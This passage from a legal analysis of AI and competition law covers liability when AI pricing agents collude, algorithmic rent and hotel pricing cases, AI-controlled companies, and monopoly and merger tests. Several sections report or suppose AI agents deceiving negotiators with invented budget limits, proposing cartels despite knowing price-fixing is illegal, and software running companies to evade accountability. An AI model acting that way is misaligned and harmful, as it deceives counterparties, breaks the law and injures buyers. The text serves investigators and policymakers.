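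Asil and Wollmann rely on *Gypsum* to establish intent. ChatGPT correctly answered that collusion raises prices and harms consumers, and that most countries consider it illegal. Critics may object that the model does not really understand this, but Asil and Wollmann reply that criminal law convicts psychopaths, who know the rules without internalising them. They then use respondeat superior to attribute the model's guilt to the firm.

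The argument about agreement is the strongest part, but it relies heavily on the human manager, who knew that a competitor had proposed a price increase and said yes. If a second AI agent had answered instead, the case would depend entirely on whether software can agree to anything. A civil court would probably still find an agreement, because both firms authorised their agents to set prices and the prices then moved as the emails proposed. The electronic contracts law supports this only by analogy. It describes the electronic agent as a tool of the person using it, but it was written to make online sales enforceable, which is a very different purpose from defining a felony.

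Their evidence of knowledge is weaker. They asked ChatGPT about the effects of collusion separately, after it had chosen a strategy, so its answers show that it could produce the right information but not that it used this information in its choice. ChatGPT was also inconsistent. In one session it said it had no authority to accept offers, and in another it recommended finding a strategy that complied with antitrust law. Agents in the vending machine tests have since proposed cartels after writing that price-fixing is illegal, which is much better evidence. It is unsettled whether a court would accept a model's written reasoning as knowledge.

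The last step, from the model to the firm, also stretches the precedents. Asil and Wollmann cite a 1972 case against Hilton Hotels to show that a company can be guilty without a guilty human. But in that case a human purchasing agent had threatened a supplier, against company policy. The court held that it could convict the company without convicting him, but it did not have to decide whether a company can be guilty when no person did anything wrong.

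### Looking for the fault in people

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay reject the idea that a machine can have criminal intent. They accept that courts may treat an agent's conduct as intentional for some purposes, such as deciding whether a company is bound by a contract its agent negotiated. But they exclude punishment, because software cannot be blamed or sanctioned in any morally meaningful way. They would instead examine the human decision to deploy the agent. Someone who releases a powerful system into a risky setting without adequate safeguards, knowing that it may misbehave, could be reckless even if they did not foresee the particular harm.

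Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, AI agents made up budget limits and cost constraints. In 50 attempts at a programming task that the experimenters kept sabotaging, no agent switched to a different goal. A company that deploys such agents will find it harder to claim that deception in pursuit of profit surprised it. The details deserve some caution because an AI coding tool ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation with little human steering.

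Their theory has a serious gap for cartels. Recklessness is not enough for criminal price-fixing under *Gypsum*, so a manager who recklessly deployed an agent would escape the section 1 offence. Gervais and Nay's other suggestion, wilful blindness, is more useful here. Courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, so a manager who hears that the pricing agent is writing to competitors and switches off the logs could be convicted. Because this would not reach a manager who never suspected anything, it gives managers a reason to remain incurious, which is a good argument for making companies keep and review their agents' records.

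Mukherjee and Chang propose a method for finding the responsible people. An investigator first examines three features of an AI system as evidence about the humans behind it: the goals it pursues, the consequences it can predict, and the safeguards built into it. The investigator then draws a diagram of every person, company and AI system involved and judges how much each contributed. If an email is flagged as possibly illegal in the agent's log and nobody at the company acts, Mukherjee and Chang would treat the company as having known about the risk.

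That may be enough for a negligence claim, but in a criminal price-fixing case the prosecutor would still want to find the person who read the warning. If a human owner planned the cartel, Mukherjee and Chang suggest a more direct approach using the "innocent agent" doctrine, under which a person who wilfully causes a blameless intermediary to commit a crime is guilty of it. This doctrine was developed for human intermediaries but fits software well. The doctrine does not cover an owner who merely asked for higher profits.

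Another danger is that prosecutors will charge whoever was closest to the machine. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable but charged the safety driver. Mukherjee and Chang want investigators to look beyond that person to design and deployment decisions. They also accept that sometimes nobody will be at fault, because the behaviour was unforeseeable and the safeguards were sound, which leaves the victims to bear the loss.

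Developers are the hardest to hold responsible, especially if they sell a general-purpose model. But a supplier can't always avoid responsibility by saying it only makes tools. In 2024 a federal court let job applicants sue the software company Workday for discrimination. The theory was that employers had delegated hiring decisions to Workday's tools, which made the company their agent. Customers can't simply shift the blame to the supplier either. In a housing case, a court held that landlords cannot outsource their duties under fair housing law to a tenant-screening company. Both rulings came early in civil cases, so they show which claims a court will hear but not who will ultimately pay.

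### Setting prices through shared software

Competitors can also coordinate without messaging each other if they all take advice from the same software. The best-known example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers, including Willow Bridge, to the suit in January 2025. According to the complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their leases and occupancy, which its software used to recommend a price for each apartment. Landlords who wanted to override a recommendation had to give a reason, and RealPage's "pricing advisors" could take up the disagreement.

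Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The software company is the hub and the landlords are the spokes, but the plaintiff also has to prove the "rim", an agreement among the landlords. The Justice Department tried to make this easier, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. It took the view that landlords joined the agreement by adopting and using the software, and that the plaintiff didn't need to show a secret meeting or any direct communication.

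The RealPage litigation has produced large settlements but no verdict on this theory. A federal judge approved the Justice Department's deal with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The deal's main term bars RealPage from using confidential data from other landlords to help set rents (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. In July, Willow Bridge agreed to a similar proposed judgment that also covers pricing software of its own.

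Renters did better financially. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Tennessee court approved about $360 million in settlements with dozens of landlords. Several states are continuing their own cases. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that they have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot.

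Two appeals courts have come closer to the legal question in cases about casino hotels that used pricing software from Cendyn. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels, but in July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a case against Atlantic City hotels. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* describes the Third Circuit's ruling as the first by a federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

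The Atlantic City guests alleged that the hotels supplied private data on their prices and occupancy and accepted about 90% of the software's recommendations, and that rates rose while occupancy fell. A hotel acting alone would normally cut its rates when rooms are empty. The hotels could override the software, but the guests alleged that this was made difficult and that each hotel was scored on how often it did so. The Third Circuit found that these claims, if true, made an agreement plausible, even though the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. The guests also did not have to explain how the software worked before they had access to the evidence, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos* notes.

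Some lawyers see a growing split between the two courts, while Mondaq's *What Happens In Vegas Stays In Vegas* attributes the outcomes to differences in the claims and alleged facts. It also proposes a "Bob Test": if it would be anticompetitive for a man named Bob to do something, it is probably anticompetitive for software to do it. For example, Bob could not lawfully collect secret prices from every hotel in town and then tell each one what to charge.

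For an investigator, whether an AI model used a rival's private data matters more than whether the firms share a supplier. The Third Circuit stressed that using a pricing algorithm is not inherently unlawful. A case against Firm A and a rival would be fairly weak if they merely rented the same AI model, but much stronger if the model used the rival's unpublished bids to advise Firm A on pricing.

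### The new state laws on pricing algorithms

California's AB 325 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers every industry. It bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an illegal agreement, and also bans coercing anyone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. An algorithm meets the definition if it has at least two users and relies on competitors' data. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the competitors acted independently.

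New York's law took effect on December 15, 2025, and covers only residential rents. It applies to landlords who follow a coordinating algorithm "knowingly or with reckless disregard", and to companies that supply one. Recklessness is therefore enough to break this law, though it is not enough for the federal crime. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025 on free-speech grounds. New Jersey followed in 2026 with two laws, one on algorithmic rent-setting and one on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices.

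None of these laws was designed for two separate agents that email each other. The California definition might cover them if they ran on a shared pricing service, but otherwise an authority would have to rely on the ordinary ban on price-fixing.

### Companies without human members

Everything so far assumes that the company has a human owner or manager. Gervais and Nay write that several US states already allow AI systems to operate a limited liability company, or LLC, without continuous human oversight. In 2014, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described a way to remove the humans altogether. A person founds an LLC and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to follow the decisions of a piece of software. The founder, who is the only member, then resigns, and the company continues to exist under the software's control.

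The arrangement is vulnerable once the founder leaves, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of autonomous systems, replied that this reading of the statutes is strained and that courts would be unlikely to accept it.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki agrees with Bayern but is much more alarmed about the consequences. He argues that software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, so closing one loophole in LLC law would achieve little. He expects such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. The software could also hide behind the company's legal identity, since governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. Davis hoped that transparency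 rules could exclude non-human owners, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a federal duty to report their real owners.

A company without members is still a legal person, so a court can fine it, seize its assets or dissolve it. But the prosecutor has nobody inside the company to question or imprison, and perhaps no human intent to attribute to it. Somebody did found the company, though, and somebody still provides its bank account and servers. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the obvious place to look for recklessness would be the founder's decision to start the software and walk away.

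Several states have responded by denying legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, went further by proposing to bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers and to make their owners and developers responsible for harm. Denying AI personhood alone does little about Bayern's company, because the LLC is the legal person and the software only controls it. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers addresses the problem more directly, although a founder could still register the company in another state.

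Gervais and Nay also oppose AI personhood, because they think existing rules can already attribute an agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it. Legislators who want to rule out AI personhood should say explicitly that a company remains responsible for what its AI agents do. Otherwise a defendant may argue that an AI agent with no legal status cannot have made an agreement.

### Firm A's agent writes to a rival

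Suppose that Firm A's pricing agent emails the pricing agent of its largest rival on March 2 and proposes that both raise prices by 10% on April 1. The rival's agent agrees, and both firms raise prices on that date. Together they hold 80% of a $10 billion market. If the public bodies that buy from them keep buying the same amount, those bodies will pay an extra $800 million a year. Firm A's owner had told the agent to increase profits and never mentioned competitors. A pricing manager received a weekly summary that mentioned the exchange.

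| Possible defendant | What a civil case must show | What a criminal case must also show |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Its agent had authority to set prices and reached an agreement with the rival | Someone at Firm A knew, or the court accepts the agent's knowledge as the firm's |
| The rival | Its agent accepted the offer and had authority to act on it | The same, for someone at the rival or for its agent |
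| Firm A's pricing manager | She took part in the agreement, for example by approving the increase | She knew what she was approving, or deliberately avoided finding out |
| Firm A's owner | The owner ordered or approved the agreement | The owner wilfully used the agent to form a cartel |
| The model's developer | It took part in the agreement or, in a separate negligence claim, failed to prevent a foreseeable harm | It knew about this agreement and intended to help |

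The civil case against the two firms is strong. The criminal case probably depends on whether the manager read the summary and what she did next. If she never opened it and had no reason to suspect anything, the prosecutor may have to rely on Asil and Wollmann's untested argument. If she read it and then approved the new prices, a human employee is guilty and respondeat superior applies as usual. The case is less clear if she read it and did nothing, because knowing about a conspiracy is not the same as joining one.

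Firm A will probably say that it would have raised its prices anyway. This claim is no defence once the agreement is proven, but it matters if the emails are ambiguous or incomplete. Investigators should check whether costs had risen, whether the two smaller rivals also raised their prices, and what price the agent was planning before March 2. If the rival's agent had refused the offer, there would be no agreement and section 1 would not apply. Asil and Wollmann mention a human precedent from the 1980s, when the president of American Airlines allegedly phoned the chairman of Braniff to propose a 20% fare increase and was turned down. Such an offer from a firm with 60% of the market may still count as attempted monopolisation.

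The investigator should immediately order both firms, their cloud providers and the model's developer to preserve:

- the emails and any other messages between the agents, with their timestamps
- the agents' instructions, including earlier versions and the names of the people who changed them
- the exact model, its settings, and the tools and permissions it had
- the agents' reasoning and saved notes from before the offer until after the increase
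- every price change, with any human approval or override
- warnings and summaries sent to staff, and records of who opened them
- test results from before deployment, and any warnings from the developer
- data on costs, demand and planned prices

The developer may have no records to hand over if its contract forbids it to keep customer data. Firm A's servers could then hold the only copy, and the firm's own AI agents may be managing those servers. An outside technician should therefore stop automatic deletion and copy the records before anyone questions the firm. The technician should also save a working copy of the agent, so that investigators can repeat the situation with different instructions and see whether the agent makes the same offer. They will need to do this many times, since Asil and Wollmann got different answers from ChatGPT to the same question.

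## Proving that a firm dominates its market unlawfully

The emails between Firm A's agent and its rival's agent would prove a cartel. But a firm with 60% of a market can also harm its customers on its own, for instance by buying smaller competitors or cutting them off from data they need. The ban on agreements does not cover a firm that acts alone, so a competition authority has to use the law on monopolies. The authority defines the market, measures the firm's share, shows what keeps newcomers out, identifies the conduct that shut out rivals, and hears the firm's justification.

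### What the authority has to prove

The US Supreme Court set out the two elements of monopolisation in its 1966 *Grinnell* decision. A firm must have monopoly power in a relevant market, and it must have gained or kept that power wilfully, as opposed to growing through a better product, business skill or historical accident. Because of the second element, Firm A's size alone is not an offence.

To prove abuse of dominance under Article 102, the authority must show that the firm is dominant in the EU or a substantial part of it, and that it abuses that position in a way that may affect trade between member states. In *United Brands* (1978), the EU's Court of Justice described dominance as the economic strength to act largely independently of competitors and customers. Later judgments gave dominant firms a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, so a discount that is lawful for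 a small rival can be unlawful for Firm A.

| Question | Monopolisation (US) | Abuse of dominance (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| What market share is enough? | No fixed figure; an influential 1945 judgment called 90% enough and 60% doubtful | 50% or more normally creates a presumption of dominance |
| Are high prices unlawful? | No | Yes, if they are unfair |
| When is selling below cost unlawful? | When the firm is also likely to recover its losses later | Often without proof that it could recover them |
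| What if the firm is not yet dominant? | It may be guilty of attempted monopolisation | Article 102 does not apply |
| Who must prove a justification? | The firm offers one, and the authority must rebut it or show that the harm is greater | The firm |

Firm A's 60% market share would be enough to presume dominance in the EU, but a US court might require a larger share. The defendant in *Grinnell* had 87%. An American authority would therefore look for direct evidence of market power, such as Firm A raising its prices and losing hardly any customers.

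Intent is less of an obstacle than in a criminal price-fixing case. In its 2001 *Microsoft* decision, a US appeals court focused on the effect of the company's conduct and used evidence of intent mainly to understand the likely effect. EU law also treats abuse as an objective matter. Firm A could not defend itself by showing that its agents worked out the scheme without human planning. Attempted monopolisation, however, requires a specific intent to monopolise, so the authority would again have to find that intent in a person or persuade a court to find it in software.

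### Defining the market

Firm A's lawyers will probably start by disputing how the market is defined. The firm makes 60% of cyber defence sales to public bodies, but if private companies buy another $50 billion of cyber defence a year, its $6 billion in sales is only 10% of the total.

Authorities settle such disputes with the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine that one company controls every product in the proposed market and ask whether it would profit from a small but lasting price increase, usually 5%. Suppose public bodies sign 100 contracts a year at $100 million each, and each contract costs $60 million to supply. The monopolist makes a profit of $4 billion. If it charges $105 million and five buyers leave for products designed for private companies, it makes $45 million on each of the remaining 95 contracts, or $4.275 billion. The increase is profitable, so cyber defence for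 public bodies is a market of its own. Losing 12 or more buyers would make the increase unprofitable. If 15 leave, for example, profit falls to $3.825 billion, and the authority has to add the products they switched to and run the test again.

Tender records are a good source for the estimate because they show who bid, who came second and whether any ministry ever bought a product made for private companies. Security clearances and procurement rules may leave a ministry with fewer options than a bank has.

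The test can mislead if the firm already charges a monopoly price. In a 1956 case about cellophane, the US Supreme Court saw that buyers would readily switch to other wrapping materials and concluded that DuPont had no monopoly. But a monopolist raises its price until a further rise would lose it too many customers to be worthwhile, so the buyers' readiness to switch may have resulted from DuPont's power. To avoid this error, the authority should start from an estimate of the competitive price, such as the price Firm A charged when its rivals were stronger.

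The authority cannot test a free product by imagining a 5% price rise, because the product has no price. The US Merger Guidelines of 2023, in which the two federal competition agencies explain how they judge mergers, allow the authority to imagine worse terms instead. For a free AI service, these could be a weaker model, tighter limits on use, or more use of the customer's data.

### Measuring concentration

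The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, in percent. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Firm A's market scores 60² + 20² + 10² + 10² = 4,200. If Firm A buys one of the rivals with 10%, the shares become 70, 20 and 10, and the index rises by 1,200 to 5,400. The rise is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 60 × 10.

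Under the 2023 guidelines, a merger is presumed unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. It is also presumed unlawful if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the HHI rises by more than 100. Firm A's purchase would fail both tests by a wide margin. Under the previous guidelines, from 2010, the presumption started at an HHI of 2,500 and a rise of 200.

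After the change of president in 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger control with the Justice Department, announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told staff in a memo that they largely restated earlier versions and would apply until the agencies adopted a revision. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter, still treats them as current, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) says they continue to shape the agencies' priorities. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a company can rebut the presumption.

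Under its 2004 guidelines, the European Commission is unlikely to object to a merger in a market with an HHI above 2,000 if the HHI rises by less than 150, so Firm A cannot rely on those guidelines either. *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies* (Lyle-Smythe, Papadopoulos-Perry and Miller, 2026) explains that the Commission published a draft on April 30, 2026, that would replace these guidelines and those of 2008 with a single framework. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported that the Commission planned to finish the framework by the end of the year.

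In a market as concentrated as Firm A's, the US presumption that a merger is unlawful is very easy to trigger. Firm A would trigger it by buying any competitor with more than 0.83% of the market, or $83 million in sales. A merger between the two smallest rivals would trigger it too, because it would raise the HHI by 200, even though one rival with 20% of the market might compete with Firm A more effectively than two with 10% each. The merging companies would have to persuade the agency of this.

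Large contracts also make these figures volatile. If a single $1 billion contract moved from Firm A to its largest rival, the shares would become 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the HHI would fall from 4,200 to 3,600. An authority should therefore average the shares over the usual length of a contract. In a monopolisation case, no HHI threshold applies, and the court will care more about how long Firm A has held its 60% share.

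### What keeps competitors out

A 60% share gives a firm little power if a newcomer can take its customers within a year. In Firm A's market, a newcomer would need security clearances and certificates. It would also need data on recent attacks, which Firm A collects from its existing clients.

Existing customers may find it expensive to leave. They adapt their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to their supplier's system, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026). If moving a ministry's systems costs $30 million and the new contract lasts five years, a rival must charge $6 million a year less for the ministry to break even. Firm A can overcharge the ministry by almost that much without losing it. The problem may grow as AI agents gain access to more of a customer's systems. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief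 from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), warns that security concerns about agents could raise switching costs and lead suppliers to bundle their products with cyber defence. The brief predicts that such bundling will benefit the more integrated technology companies.

An AI-directed firm may leave unusually good evidence of its market power. If Firm A's pricing agent recorded that a ministry "cannot leave before 2029" and then raised the price, the authority has much of the evidence it needs. Investigators who have obtained a working copy of the agent could also have it price the same contract with and without a strong rival in the tender. A much higher price without the rival would suggest that Firm A has market power wherever that rival is absent. Courts have not yet had to decide how much weight to give such an experiment, and Firm A would certainly argue that the copy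 behaved differently from the original.

### Conduct that excludes rivals

The authority must next distinguish hard competition from exclusion. Loyalty rebates are often disputed because they look like low prices. Suppose a ministry needs 100 software licences at $1,000 each. It has to buy at least 70 from Firm A, because part of its network runs on nothing else, but competitors could supply the other 30. Firm A offers 10% off every licence if the ministry buys all 100 from it.

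With the rebate, the ministry pays $90,000. If it buys only 70 licences from Firm A, it loses the rebate and pays $70,000, so a rival has to supply the remaining 30 for less than $20,000, or $667 each. A rival that spends $700 per licence, as Firm A does, would lose money on every one. Firm A still makes $20,000 on the whole order. The ministry gets a discount this year but may have no one else to buy from in a few years.

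American authorities pursue this kind of conduct outside AI. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that an FTC settlement requires the pesticide company Corteva to end loyalty rebates that the agency alleged had restricted sales of cheaper generic products. The Justice Department sued the hospital system OhioHealth in February 2026, alleging that it used its size to force insurers into contracts that kept out lower-cost health plans.

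A case against a firm that refuses to supply its competitors is harder to prove. Under *Trinko*, US companies generally have no duty to help their rivals, though courts have made an exception for a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement for no apparent reason except to hurt a competitor. EU law can require a dominant firm to supply an input that rivals cannot do without. When Firm A's agents delay or withdraw the threat data that two smaller competitors depend on, the authority has a better case if Firm A had sold them the data for years. The agents' delivery logs would show whether the competitors' data arrived later than everyone else's, and whether the delays coincided with tenders.

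### Hearing Firm A's justification

Firm A might say that large orders are cheaper to serve, or that the data contained a client's secrets. The authority should check both claims against the records. A rebate that reflects lower costs should be about as large as the saving, and Firm A could remove a client's name from the data without withholding all of it. If the authority cannot rebut a justification, it can still win under the approach in *Microsoft* by showing that the harm to competition outweighs the benefit.

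In a merger case, Firm A could argue that the rival it wants to buy is about to go bankrupt. US law recognises this "failing firm" defence, but it is difficult to use. The rival must face a grave probability of failure, have little or no prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy, and have looked for a less harmful buyer. Mondaq's review describes how the FTC handled Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital that lost more than $37 million in 2025. The agency asked the hospital to look for alternatives to OhioHealth, a local competitor, and in September 2026 Adena Health, which had no hospital in the county, announced that it would buy Fairfield. A public buyer worried about losing a small cyber defence supplier could ask for the same search. The authority should also find out why the supplier is failing, since the cause may be that Firm A withheld data from it.

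### Falling prices and changing leaders

AI prices are falling fast, whereas monopolists usually keep prices high. According to the OECD, the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 6% a month. A supplier that kept its price and model unchanged for a month would therefore become about 6% more expensive relative to the market, which is more than the 5% price rise used in the hypothetical monopolist test.

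A falling price doesn't rule out market power, because competition might have pushed it down further. An authority could compare Firm A's prices with its costs. If the AI models Firm A rents became 80% cheaper while its ministries paid the same, Firm A kept a saving that competitors would normally have forced it to share. The comparison needs care because computing is only part of Firm A's costs. The OECD also points out that agents use far more tokens (the small pieces of text by which developers charge) for each task, so a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls.

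Leadership also changes quickly. The OECD plots the best performance available at each price and finds that a model typically stays on this frontier for only a few months. A monopolisation case can take years, so the company that led when the authority began investigating may be far behind by the time of the judgment.

But a firm can make the best model without having the most customers. A ministry in the middle of a five-year contract will stay with its supplier even if the leading model changes several times. The OECD concedes that data on market shares are hard to obtain, so the evidence of turnover among leading firms comes mostly from the quality and price of their models. In Firm A's market, an authority would do better to count how many ministries changed supplier when a better product appeared.

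### Whether AI tends towards monopoly

Some economists and lawyers fear that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at a lower total cost than two. Training an advanced model is very expensive, but answering one more question costs little, so two companies that train similar models pay the large training cost twice. A popular model may also collect more data from its users, which improves it and attracts still more users.

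Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the training cost is small compared with the market. They estimate that training a model such as GPT-5 costs about $1 billion and running OpenAI's service perhaps $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. By the formula alone, one developer would still be cheaper than two, because it would avoid a second training run. But a duplicated cost of $1 billion is unlikely to deter competitors from entering a market that size.

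Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million to train GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported spending just over $5 million on the final training run of its V3 model, which performed better. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that others can now reuse DeepSeek's because it published its method.

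DeepSeek and others also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib estimate that these models are about six months behind the leaders. A company can then charge a monopoly price for a task only until an open model can do it.

They also doubt that user data will protect the leaders as it protected social networks. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on problems with checkable answers, so the quality of those problems matters more than the number of users. The argument is plausible for mathematics and programming but less convincing for cyber defence, where records of real attacks on ministries may be hard to replace with invented ones.

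The OECD's figures support the claim that AI models face real competition. The number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Over three years, the number of developers on the price and quality frontier grew from two to eight. But almost all the leading models come from the US or China, so a European ministry that wants a domestic supplier has far fewer to choose from.

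In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues that leaders in digital markets often fall suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone arrived. He compares early action against AI companies to punishing crimes before anyone commits them. His example of Facebook's decline is weaker than it looks. The share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, but the same survey shows that Instagram's share rose from 52% to 62%. Facebook's owner had bought Instagram in 2012, so it kept many of the users that Facebook lost. Barnett also lists only leaders that fell, and a fair test would count those that stayed on top.

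The evidence of concentration is much stronger for the inputs. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, in 2023, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. These figures are three years old, and Google and others now design competing chips. But the five largest US technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Few newcomers could raise such sums. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips, cloud computing and training data out of their analysis, so their conclusion covers only the models.

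Marciniak argues that a market with many competing models can still be concentrated if they all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. His article reviews earlier research and adds no new measurements, but an authority can check this directly by asking each of Firm A's competitors whose chips and servers it uses. If they all rent from a company that also owns a stake in Firm A, the market may be less competitive than it appears from a list of four bidders.

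The cheap followers also need leading developers to keep selling their best models, or at least need some way to learn from those models. The OECD warns that a developer could offer its most capable models only to selected customers. If an AI company used its best system mainly to build the next one, and this sped up AI research, its lead could grow even while the price of older models kept falling. An authority that watched only public prices might miss the growing lead.

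Goldstein and Salib advise against intervening for now, even if AI companies have some market power. They argue that high profits encourage innovation, as they do under patent law, and that price controls could remove the incentive to build better models. Unlike a patent, however, a monopoly protected by excluding rivals need not end after a fixed term. Goldstein and Salib's advice is mainly an argument against regulating AI companies like utilities, and it does not excuse Firm A if it drives out a rival by withholding data.

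### Deals that avoid merger review

US companies must report large mergers to the agencies before completing them. The lowest reporting threshold for 2026 is a deal value of $133.9 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced* (2026). For deals above $535.5 million, the parties' size no longer affects whether they must report. If Firm A bought a rival with $1 billion in yearly sales, it would almost certainly have to report the deal.

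It could try to get the same result without buying the company. In an "acqui-hire", a large firm hires a smaller one's founders and engineers and takes a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that no voting shares or productive assets change hands, so the parties argue that they need no clearance. Suppose Firm A does this to a competitor with 10% of the market, and the competitor can then no longer bid. If all the competitor's customers move to Firm A, the HHI reaches 5,400, the same as after a merger. If the customers spread across the three remaining firms in proportion to those firms' shares, it reaches about 5,060. An AI-directed firm might not need the engineers if it could license the rival's models and data and have its own agents do the work.

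Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of the AI company Inflection, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology. The European Commission made no decision on the deal, for jurisdictional reasons. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed it under merger law and cleared it, which established that hiring a team can count as a merger in Britain. Mayer Brown adds that the Commission is watching whether transfers of skilled AI staff amount to mergers under EU law, and that its draft guidelines would allow closer scrutiny of them.

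American agencies have not yet challenged an acqui-hire. Ferguson confirmed in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether companies structure these deals to avoid reporting them. Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026) reports that the agency asked for public comment on acqui-hires in March and expected to propose new rules by the end of the year. The FTC now has less information about ordinary mergers because a federal court in Texas struck down its expanded reporting form in February. Companies can use the older, shorter form while the FTC appeals.

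Partnerships are another way to gain influence without a merger. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. All three investors also sell the computing power that AI developers need. Barnett finds these arrangements mostly beneficial because the large companies supply money and computing power while the developers supply ideas. Most developers also deal with several platforms, which makes it hard for any one platform to shut out the others. Goldstein and Salib add that Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is hostile as often as it is cooperative.

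An authority can test Barnett's view in each case by reading the contracts. A minority investor can still harm competition if it can veto the developer's other deals, see the developer's confidential plans, or decide when the developer gets scarce computing power. If Firm A bought 15% of a rival and the right to see the rival's bids, it would gain much of what it wants from a merger, but the two firms' market shares would still be counted separately in the HHI.

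### Nvidia and Hugging Face

The largest test of US policy on AI mergers in 2026 is Nvidia's plan to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. According to Nvidia figures reported in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*, the platform has more than 18 million users, 200,000 companies and at least three million shared models. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and says Hugging Face will keep working with other chip makers.

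The HHI is little help here because Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face mainly hosts models, so the purchase barely changes the shares in either market. The authority has to ask instead whether Nvidia could use the platform against its competitors and whether it would profit from doing so. For example, Nvidia could make models slower to download or harder to run for users of rival chips. If developers could easily publish their models elsewhere, this would mostly damage the platform Nvidia had bought. If they could not, Nvidia might gain far more from extra chip sales than it lost from users leaving.

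The department is also continuing a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have looked into whether Nvidia unfairly offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. If it did, networking competitors could lose sales even with a better product, because customers would be buying Nvidia's equipment to get its chips. In 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired the company's engineers in a deal that UA.News puts at $20 billion. Officials have also examined Nvidia's purchases of SchedMD, whose software helps run supercomputers important to national security, and of Run:ai, whose software makes AI chips more efficient.

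None of this shows that Nvidia broke the law, and the investigation may end without a case. Politics could complicate the decision. President Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia stock, although Reuters found no indication that he is involved. Skadden notes that the head of the department's Antitrust Division left at the end of June and that the Senate had not confirmed a successor. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* describes allegations of political interference in several other merger cases and says that states and private parties are stepping in where they see gaps in federal enforcement.

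The European Commission has concentrated on conduct. In December 2025, it opened two formal investigations, one into whether Meta was shutting rival AI providers out of WhatsApp and the other into whether Google was using publishers' content for its AI services on unfair terms. The first concerns access to users and the second access to data, both of which competitors need. In the UK, the CMA opened an investigation in February 2026 into hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data provider, but that case concerns price coordination rather than dominance.

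### The FTC's investigation of AI laboratories

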